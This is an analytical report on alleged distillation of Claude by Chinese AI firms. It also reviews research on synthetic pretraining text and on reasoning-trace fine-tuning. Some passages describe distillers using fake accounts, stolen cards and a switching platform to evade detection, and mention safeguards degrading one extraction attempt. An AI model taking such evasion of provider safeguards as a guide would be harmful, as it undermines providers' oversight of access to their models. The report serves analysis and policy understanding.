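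Lambert agreed that MiniMax's and Moonshot's collections could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not think distillation was a crucial factor in what Chinese companies achieve after pretraining. The agencies make a much stronger claim, that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence, like the effort by distillers that CNAS cites, shows that the data was worth collecting, but not how much it contributed to the resulting models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

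The advisory also lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they don't explain the discrepancy. It casts doubt on the details of the list more than on the general accusation.

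Beijing has called similar earlier complaints from American companies groundless, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Martindale reports that in September, after the advisory, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Neither response addresses the specific accounts or dates that Anthropic cites.

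Other critics accept that distillation happens but question why only Chinese companies should be held responsible. Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models partly supports them. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside its own $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. However, Anthropic objects mainly to the fake accounts, stolen cards and secrecy, and Musk did not admit to any of these.

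### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

The most specific dispute concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot previewed on 16 July 2026. Six days later Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that Kratsios described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published. The September advisory also alleged that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3.

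The main objection is that Moonshot had too little time. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) gives 1 July as Fable's release date, which leaves 15 days before the K3 preview. But Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the safety document that accompanies a new model, is dated 9 June. Moonshot had at most 37 days from that date, unless it had earlier access.

Moonshot could have collected plenty of text in that time, if MiniMax really did switch to a new Claude model within a day, but using the text would have taken longer. Lambert describes the first round of SFT as the start of a long process, in which the developer generates and filters more data, then refines the model with extensive RL. He concludes that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher, although it could help later models. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally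 in April or May, but offered no evidence.

The timing argument doesn't completely rule out Fable, because a developer can add a small batch of fine-tuning data near the end of training, and 37 days is enough for that. But such a late addition would only refine a nearly finished model, so it would be odd to credit Fable with K3's main abilities. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls restrict. If so, part of K3's strength may come from computing power that Moonshot wasn't supposed to have.

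Some observers thought K3's answers showed that it had been trained on Claude's outputs. According to The Insider, a screenshot of K3 introducing itself as Claude circulated soon after its release, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Lambert believes that models pick up this habit from SFT on another model's text, especially its reasoning. That makes some training on Claude's text likely. K3's use of the name is weak evidence of anything more specific, because Claude conversations also circulate on the public internet and in resellers' data, and the name "Claude" doesn't reveal which Claude model wrote the text. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence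 for the distillation claims, and that some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations.

Anthropic's September report casts some doubt on the government's version. Anthropic says only one of the misuse cases in the report, a distillation case, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It says the vast majority of Moonshot's forwarded requests went to Opus, an older and less capable series of Claude models. The report covers selected cases, and the government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or has not published. But Anthropic has the best view of Fable's traffic, and its account of Moonshot, published seven weeks after Kratsios's statement, doesn't mention Fable.

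K3 may well have learned from Claude anyway. The advisory lists several older Claude models among Moonshot's teacher models, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and these had been available long enough that their outputs could have been used at every stage of K3's training.

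## Closed-model text in the pretraining of smaller models

A model learns most of its general knowledge in pretraining, so a rival that wanted a closed model's broad knowledge as well as its coding skills might include text generated by that model in its own pretraining data.

Closed-model output can affect a smaller model's pretraining data in four ways. A developer can ask the closed model to write whole documents, such as textbook chapters. It can also ask the model to rewrite existing web pages more clearly. Or it can ask for labels, such as a score for how educational a page is, and use them to decide which pages to keep. The fourth way needs no access to the model, because people post chatbot-written articles, code and conversations on the web, and crawlers collect them.

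The best-documented case is Phi, a line of small models from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The early Phi models are obsolete, but Microsoft published a lot about how it made their training data.

### Phi-1: labels, textbooks and exercises

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe phi-1, a Python-writing model with 1.3 billion weights, in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They started with over 35 billion tokens of public code, but considered much of it poor teaching material because many files only set constants or made no sense without other files. They used GPT-4 to rate the educational value of about 100,000 samples, then trained a simple classifier on the ratings to filter the rest, keeping about 6 billion tokens. They also used GPT-3.5 to generate just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

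Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions from descriptions. The reported scores were 47% for GPT-3.5, which generated the textbooks used to train phi-1, and 67% for GPT-4.

GPT-4's ratings of the code and fine-tuning on the exercises raised phi-1's score more than GPT-3.5's textbooks did. A version of phi-1 with 350 million weights levelled off at 12.2% when it trained on the unfiltered code. With less than half as much training, it reached 17.7% on code filtered using GPT-4's ratings, even though GPT-4 had rated only a small sample. Adding the textbooks raised the score to 20.1%. For the full-size phi-1, the biggest gain came after pretraining, when fine-tuning on the exercises raised its score from 29% to 50.6%. The exercises have the same form as the test, so the final score measures skill at writing short functions more than general programming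 ability.

A model asked repeatedly for a Python textbook tends to write much the same one each time. Gunasekar and colleagues got more variety by specifying a topic and an audience for each textbook, and a function name for each exercise. A more detailed prompt template in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) supplies a topic, subtopics, keywords and a list of possible readers, then asks for several passages of increasing difficulty and a multiple-choice question.

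Microsoft soon applied the approach to ordinary language. Its next model, phi-1.5, could handle many kinds of prompts without instruction fine-tuning. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) tentatively attributes this to the exercises and answers in the synthetic textbooks the model was trained on.

### Phi-4 and its teacher

By December 2024, Microsoft was using far more synthetic text. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a model with 14 billion weights that trained on about 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats:

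| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Passes over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Papers, books and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Model-generated text therefore made up at least 55% of phi-4's pretraining tokens. The report gives a total of about 400 billion tokens for its synthetic datasets, which matches neither the 290 billion in the first row nor the 580 billion in the first two rows combined.

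The researchers made 50 types of dataset, each starting from "seeds" such as passages from web pages, books and code, so little of this text came from simply asking a model to write something. A model might turn a passage into an exercise, criticise the exercise and then write a harder version. For programming, it might read existing code and write an instruction that the code would satisfy. The researchers also collected questions from websites and generated several answers to each. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct.

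Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, and said that minor errors in a seed could severely degrade the documents made from it. A rival that bought the same number of tokens without good seeds would probably get a worse dataset.

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which the report calls its teacher, on two of the 13 tests in the main comparison. It scored 56.1 to GPT-4o's 50.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the MATH result, because phi-4 also outscored much larger models on American school math competitions held after Microsoft collected its training data. GPT-4o won the other 11 tests, some narrowly. On Microsoft's own test, made up mostly of questions its staff wrote, GPT-4o scored 72.4 to phi-4's 56.2.

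The widest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts such as the margin of victory in a British constituency in 1906. GPT-4o scored 39.4 and phi-4 scored 3.0. Phi-4's score slightly understates its knowledge, because Microsoft had trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and it scored higher before this training. But according to the report, small models like phi-4 can answer only 5–10% of these questions correctly, so guessing wouldn't have closed the gap.

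Phi-4's poor recall is due partly to its size and partly to its synthetic training text. Microsoft trained a model with 13 billion weights entirely on synthetic text and compared it with phi-3-medium, a model of similar size whose training data also included ordinary web pages. The synthetic-only model did better on most tests, scoring 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, but it scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the TriviaQA deficit fell to 7.7 points, presumably because the rewrites kept some of the facts in the original pages.

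### How a student can beat its teacher

A model can learn from GPT-4o's text and then beat GPT-4o. One explanation is that the student trains on answers that are better than the teacher's typical answer. Suppose a teacher gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time. If the developer asks 11 times and keeps the majority answer, that answer will be right about 75% of the time, provided the errors are independent. In practice a model often repeats the same mistake, so the gain is smaller. Running code against tests, or checking a solution against a known answer, removes errors more reliably.

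The student model can also specialise. GPT-4o has to serve all kinds of customers, while phi-4's developers chose their data for reasoning and question answering. As a result, phi-4 is weak at following detailed formatting instructions. Gunasekar and colleagues had already said that a student could plausibly outperform its teacher on a narrow task.

Training after pretraining partly explains why phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA. After supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 scored 47.3, below GPT-4o. It moved ahead after training on pairs of better and worse responses. To build the first set of pairs, the researchers had phi-4 attempt questions with known answers many times and looked for single tokens that sharply changed its chance of success. Training then made the helpful tokens more likely and the harmful ones less likely.

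Abdin and colleagues say their results show that their techniques go beyond distillation. The claim is fair, because human-written questions, known answers and program tests all added information that GPT-4o's ordinary replies lack. That added information also makes phi-4's two wins poor evidence of how much a student can learn from a teacher's text alone.

### Rewriting the web

After the early Phi models, many developers switched from having models write textbooks to having them rewrite web pages. A model might turn a rambling forum thread into a clear explanation, or a news article into questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) calls rewriting the dominant approach of 2025 and lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using it or benefiting from it. The model that rewrites the pages, called the generator, doesn't have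 to supply the facts.

Several groups have compared mixtures of synthetic and natural text while keeping the rest of the training the same. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani et al., 2025) trained over 1,000 models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting text.

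| Study | Student size (weights) | Training tokens per student | Synthetic share | Effect of a larger generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | up to 200 billion | best at about 30% | no gain from 8 to 70 billion weights |
| Maini and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | 180 billion to 1 trillion | 40%, fixed | little gain from 3 to 8 billion |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 500 million to 6.2 billion | 21 billion | best at 60–80% | little or no gain from 1 to 27 billion |

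Kang and colleagues found that, with a large training budget, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no faster than natural text. Invented textbooks by themselves were clearly worse, and in small runs they made up less than 5% of the best mixture.

Maini and colleagues report that a student with 8 billion weights needed 23.2 billion tokens of their mixture to match what it learned from 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up over Nvidia's synthetic dataset was 2.7-fold. The larger figure overstates the benefit of rewriting, because they rewrote pages from a better collection than the baseline. They also work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Neither group's speed-up accounts for generating the synthetic text.

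The disagreement over the best share probably comes from how each group measured success. Kang and colleagues tested how well a student predicted ordinary text, and a student trained mostly on rewrites sees less of that text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which look more like the rewritten text, with its tables, worked problems and lists of questions. They acknowledge that some of their gain may come from this match in format. In their tests, rewriting pages as tables raised one reading-comprehension score by 18.7 points but lowered scores on everyday common sense.

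Results also differ on whether larger students benefit from a higher share of synthetic text. When Kang and colleagues increased the student's size but not its training data, synthetic text became less useful. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite in runs of about a trillion tokens. The best share rose from about 12.5% for a student with 3 billion weights to about 25% for one with 6 billion, and the optimum for the larger student could be higher because 25% was the highest share tested on it. In those runs, the alternative to synthetic text was repeating real text, which helps less each time. A developer that has run short of good web pages therefore has more reason to use synthetic text than one that still has plenty.

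### Whether the generator has to be a strong one

Students apparently don't learn much more from rewritten text when the generator is stronger, which makes access to the best closed models less valuable for this kind of pretraining. Kang and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 8 billion weights wrote better training text than the version with 3 billion. The version with 70 billion did no better than the one with 8 billion, and did worse when asked for polished, encyclopaedia-like prose. Maini and colleagues compared four generators, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced slightly better training data than the others.

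Niklaus and colleagues suggest that a generator that follows instructions better can still produce worse training data if its outputs are too alike. They compared two small models that turned web pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained complete solutions, yet students learned more from SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs, 7,619 began with the word "Problem". Busbridge and colleagues' capacity gap, in which a student learns less from a teacher that is too far ahead, might also contribute, although they measured it with token probabilities rather than text.

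The result may not extend to documents that the generator invents, because then it has to supply the knowledge itself. Maini and colleagues did find that an 8-billion-weight model summarising web pages was nearly as useful as a larger model writing textbooks, with student models averaging 46.7% and 47.1% respectively. But both generators were open-weight models, and the tests covered fairly basic knowledge and reasoning. None of these comparisons included a frontier closed model writing, for example, advanced chemistry exercises for a large student. Niklaus and colleagues also found an exception in their own data, where one elaborate prompt that required planning before rewriting worked better with a 4-billion-weight generator than with a 1-billion-weight one.

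### Model collapse and the open web

Some researchers worry that training on model-written text will make models steadily worse, an effect called model collapse. A model writes common words and ideas a little too often and rare ones not often enough. If each new model trains on text from the one before it, the rare material can disappear.

Whether training on synthetic text leads to model collapse depends on the conditions. Kang and colleagues recount that the original work on collapse studied models trained over several rounds on their own output, or on mixtures that included it. Later papers reported harm after a single round, in one case when only 1% of the data was synthetic. That experiment used a collection of children's stories and a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 124 million weights. Much of the supporting theory concerns far simpler models than today's chatbots.

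Kang and colleagues tested only a single round, with larger students and more varied text. Rewritten web pages caused no collapse, and their projections suggest that mixing in some synthetic text eventually beats using only natural text. Invented textbooks, however, produced a pattern like the predicted one, with higher loss on many kinds of ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues found that every kind of rewritten text worked better when mixed with original web pages than alone, though the difference was tiny for mathematics problems.

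Buying text from a stronger model and mixing it with human writing is much closer to these single-round experiments than to training a model repeatedly on its own output. Model collapse therefore doesn't look like a serious obstacle to distillation, although a lack of variety does.

The model-written pages already on the web are harder to assess. A developer that crawls the web collects some closed-model text unintentionally, and can't easily tell how much. Each new generation of models adds more, so training on successive crawls could come to resemble the repeated rounds in the collapse experiments, except that new human writing is also being added. A rival gets this text for free but doesn't choose the questions it answers. A model trained on it can pick up a closed model's style or name, but the text is a poor source for acquiring a particular body of knowledge.

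### What a rival could buy

The Phi and rewriting results can be used to estimate the cost of closed-model text for pretraining. These estimates use the illustrative API prices from the discussion of Anthropic's figures, $5 to $25 per million tokens, and an assumed $3 per hour to rent an Nvidia H100 processor.

| Purchase | Volume | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 100,000 samples, as for phi-1 | 100 million tokens, at 1,000 per sample | $500–$2,500 |
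| Textbooks and exercises, as for phi-1 | about 1.2 billion tokens | $6,000–$30,000 |
| Synthetic text and web rewrites, as for phi-4 | 580 billion tokens | $2.9–14.5 million |
| Web rewrites from a closed model | 486 billion tokens | $2.4–12 million |
| The same volume from a small open-weight model | 486 billion tokens, 14,700 processor-hours | about $44,000 |

The last row is based on FinePhrase, a public dataset that Niklaus and colleagues generated with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Generating it would take about six days on 100 H100s. Buying the same amount of text from a closed model would cost at least 50 times as much, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it would produce a better student model. A rival that wants rewritten web pages is therefore better off generating them itself.

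Using a closed model to rate training text costs almost nothing, and in phi-1's case the ratings helped more than the synthetic textbooks did. Rating also takes so few requests that a developer looking for mass collection of its model's outputs might never notice it.

That leaves text for which the generator's ability matters, such as difficult exercises, correct solutions and clear explanations of specialist subjects. Phi-4 shows that a few hundred billion tokens of such text can make a small model strong at scientific and mathematical questions. The actual cost would be higher than the table shows, because the 580 billion tokens don't include drafts, criticisms or rejected answers.

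Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would be enough text to pretrain a smaller model if they averaged a few thousand tokens each, though Anthropic says Alibaba mainly wanted reasoning traces.

Rare facts are much harder to get from a closed model's outputs. The rival has to ask about each one, which means knowing roughly what to ask, and it often can't tell a correct answer about an obscure person from an invented one. Most of these facts also come from public pages, which the rival could crawl more cheaply and with fewer errors. It can't do this for facts the closed model learned from private or licensed data, and those are the hardest for it to ask about or check. Stolen weights would contain whatever the model had retained from this data, whether or not the thief knew it was there.

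A rival near the frontier would train a much larger student than phi-4, which could store more facts. The effect of training such a student on hundreds of billions of tokens from a closed model is uncertain, because the largest student in these mixture studies had 8 billion weights. Kang and colleagues say their trends still need checking on models with more than 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens.

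## Training on visible reasoning traces

Anthropic says that Alibaba collected Claude's outputs mainly for their reasoning traces. Experiments since January 2025 have shown that fine-tuning on as few as a thousand traces can turn an ordinary chat model into one that solves half the problems in a hard mathematics competition. In most of these experiments, the teacher was an open-weight model or a service that still displayed its traces, so the distillers had better access to traces than customers of closed models usually have today.

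### What a trace adds to an answer

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number between 0 and 999. A student model trained only on answers sees the number for each problem but not how to find it. A written solution is more useful, though it normally contains only the steps that worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. R1's traces contain plenty of both. On competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, which answers without a long trace, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

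In SFT on traces, the student has to predict every token of the reasoning as well as the answer (*MI-Distillation*, 2026), so a single problem supplies thousands of predictions. For example, a trace might solve an equation, substitute the result back in, show that it doesn't fit, and return to the line where a minus sign was dropped. The student learns to predict a substitution after a result, and a return to earlier steps after a mismatch. Such traces should also reduce exposure bias, because they include mistakes followed by recoveries, which are rare in polished answers.

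Students pick up habits such as self-correction from reasoning traces. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 that share a pretrained model but had different supervised fine-tuning. The version trained to write traces corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the version trained to answer directly. In both versions, answers were correct more often when the response included self-correction and less often when it admitted uncertainty. The lower rate may only mean that models hesitate over harder problems. Either way, hesitant-sounding text is poor evidence that a student has learned to reason well.

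The details of a trace seem to matter less than one would expect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on synthetic grade-school problems whose every step a program could check. Scrambling the tokens in 10% of the sentences in the training traces hardly lowered accuracy, although no trace then passed the check. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that plain imitation through SFT pushes the student towards the teacher's weak steps as hard as towards its strong ones.

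### DeepSeek's distilled models

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. It used only supervised fine-tuning, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning would have improved the smaller models substantially.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. LiveCodeBench is a programming test. For the majority vote, each student attempted every AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer.

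| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME, majority vote | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
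| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

MATH scores fall only modestly as the student shrinks. The 32-billion-weight student scores 3 points below R1, and even the smallest scores only 13 points below. The smallest student trails R1 by much more on AIME (51 points) and GPQA (38 points). Its GPQA score of 33.8% is not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

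MATH is a partly misleading measure because many of its problems are fairly easy. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on it without a long reasoning trace, but only 9.3% on AIME. A distiller who reported only MATH scores could make a very small student look nearly as good as R1.

The majority votes suggest that smaller students lose reliability as well as ability. The 7-billion-weight Qwen student solved 55.5% of AIME problems in a single attempt, but voting raised this to 83.3%, one problem out of 30 behind R1's own majority vote. The student could solve most of the problems but often made mistakes along the way. A company can recover some of this loss by running the student many times, though this takes more computing. Voting also raised the smallest student's score by 24 points, but only to 52.7%. Voting works only when attempts end in short answers that a program can compare.

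The Llama student with 70 billion weights did best on GPQA, but the Qwen student with less than half as many weights beat it on AIME. GPQA depends more on scientific knowledge, and a larger model can store more of it. Qwen's pretraining may have included more mathematics. Training on traces builds on what a student has already learned, so the results also depend on the choice of student.

### How few traces are enough

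In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest dataset that would produce a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and got a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a Google model whose API returned its reasoning at the time. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

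Their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. They kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process more than the answers.

The table compares s1 with two other student models of the same size. The first row shows the ordinary chat model that Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned to make s1.

| Model (32 billion weights) | Traces | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
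|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

A thousand traces gave about half the AIME improvement that DeepSeek got from 800,000. The comparison is imperfect because the teachers differ, and Gemini itself scored only 60.0% on AIME. Of the two students that learned from R1, the one trained on 47 times as many examples scored 9 points higher on AIME and 4 points higher on GPQA. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its quantity. The first thousand examples seem to matter most, but a developer that wants the last 20 points on AIME evidently needs many more.

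Much of s1's efficiency came from how its training examples were selected. A thousand examples drawn at random from the same pool gave 36.7% on AIME. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved than with the selected thousand, but took 394 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours instead of 7.

The 50.0% score doesn't include the effect of "budget forcing", the technique s1 is best known for. Software prevents the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. This raised the AIME score to 56.7%. *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the link between s1's thinking time and its score came mainly from cutting the reasoning short, and that models without distillation behave the same way. This criticism doesn't affect the rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, which came from fine-tuning.

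Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student could already reason because it had seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that the thousand traces merely activated the ability. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) holds instead that a teacher's traces can add new reasoning patterns, which the student can then explore in RL. Each view could be true of different datasets. Activation is the more plausible account of s1, since a thousand examples can't teach much mathematics. If so, s1 provides little evidence about whether traces could give a student an ability that its pretraining had not prepared it for.

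A dataset like s1's would cost very little to collect from a closed model that displayed its traces. At 10,000 tokens per trace and the earlier illustrative prices of $5 to $25 per million tokens, the full pool of 59,000 traces would cost about $3,000 to $15,000. Fine-tuning on the selected 1,000 of them would cost about $21 at $3 per processor-hour.

The s1 result doesn't necessarily contradict Lambert's view that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter much. s1 started from a model that didn't yet reason at length, while DeepSeek had been making reasoning models for a year. A small set of traces can teach a model to reason at length, but there is no reason to expect a similar improvement in a model that already does.

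### OpenThoughts and the choice of data

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report the most systematic public study of how to build a trace dataset. They ran over 1,000 experiments. They typically changed one step of the process at a time, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 31,600 examples, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. R1 was the teacher unless they were comparing teachers.

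| Choice | Options compared | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Source of programming questions | best source / worst of 27 | 38.8 / 21.6 |
| Number of programming sources | two / sixteen | 41.3 / 36.4 |
| Answers per science question | sixteen / one | 36.2 / 35.0 |
| Mathematics answers kept | random half / those a GPT model approved | 41.6 / 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B / R1 | 44.2 / 41.6 |

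The choice of training questions mattered most. Adding questions from more sources lowered the trained model's scores, because the extra variety didn't make up for the weaker questions. Choosing questions that a model rated as difficult or answered at length also helped.

Asking the teacher the same question 16 times worked about as well as asking 16 different questions once each. This helps a distiller because good questions are scarce. With 16 answers to each, 75,000 questions would yield 1.2 million examples.

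None of the methods for removing wrong answers gave a significant benefit. This agrees with s1, where nearly half the solutions were wrong. It would be risky to assume the same for every kind of task, because a flawed solution to a hard mathematics problem can still contain many good steps, while a program that deletes the wrong file is a worse training example.

Guha and colleagues combined their best choices in OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The model they trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, solved 69.0% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size in the same test setup. DeepSeek had needed a student twice as large to reach that level. The smaller students in DeepSeek's table therefore scored lower partly because of their training data, and a small student can learn more than those scores suggest.

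OpenThinker3's reported lead of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's model on GPQA deserves less weight. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to under 5 points. The two scores for DeepSeek's model differ by more than that, evidently because the two groups ran the test differently.

Buying 1.2 million traces of 10,000 tokens each from a closed model would cost $60,000 to $300,000, probably near the top of that range because nearly all the text is output. Training is cheaper. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), training a student with 32 billion weights for one pass over 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples took about 20 hours on 16 H100s. At that rate, one pass over all 1.2 million examples would cost roughly $11,500.

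Open datasets have continued to appear, but these sources don't establish which is now the strongest. The Allen Institute drew on OpenThoughts for the recipe of Olmo 3, whose trace dataset is called Dolci Think SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-weight version scored 94.4% on MATH after SFT on this dataset, against 94.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. Both scores are too close to the maximum to separate the two datasets. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues turned to data for models that carry out tasks with tools. NVIDIA (2026) also describes the training data and recipes for its Nemotron models as open.

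### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1 in Guha and colleagues' experiments, even though R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA and 23 points higher on JEEBench, another science test. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across more models. Yang, Lai and colleagues had 11 teachers write traces for 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five students on each teacher's traces separately. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers and three of the students.

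| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 45.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |

Every student in the table did better with a teacher of 4 billion weights than with one of 235 billion. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was a poor teacher for all of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that its style of reasoning was too unfamiliar to models from another family.

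One proposed measure gives better scores to traces that surprise the student without being foreign to it. It uses each token's surprisal, $-\log p$ under the student, and its rank in the student's list of likely next tokens. The score is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and a lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 5% that ranks second has a ratio of 2/3.0, or 0.67. A token that the student already expects with 90% probability teaches it almost nothing and has a ratio of 9.5. The student would hardly have considered a token with a probability of 0.01% that ranks 500th, which has a ratio of 54. Across whole traces, the ratio predicted the ordering of students' results with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

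The measure requires the student's probabilities but only text from the teacher. A customer of a closed model could therefore test a small sample of traces before paying for a large dataset, if the service displays traces.

Leaving out steps can also make a teacher worse. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost identical accuracy and finds that switching to the one trained to reason concisely lowered the student's score from 58.96 to 56.88. The student in that method copies the teacher's token preferences, so the effect could differ under SFT. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work in which small students learned better from short solutions, so a solution can evidently be too long for a small student to follow as well as too compressed for it to reproduce.

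Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, reports that Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts have both struggled to switch to the most capable teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected smaller model. QwQ-32B has remained a useful teacher for especially long. *From Weeks to Hours* (November 2026) describes an automatic method for choosing a teacher that still picked QwQ-32B for medical reasoning, though only from models small enough to fit on the researchers' processors.

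Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt that access to Claude or GPT explains the strength of Chinese open-weight models. If a good open-weight teacher works equally well, a developer can avoid using fake accounts. The argument is strongest for skills that open-weight teachers already have, such as competition mathematics.

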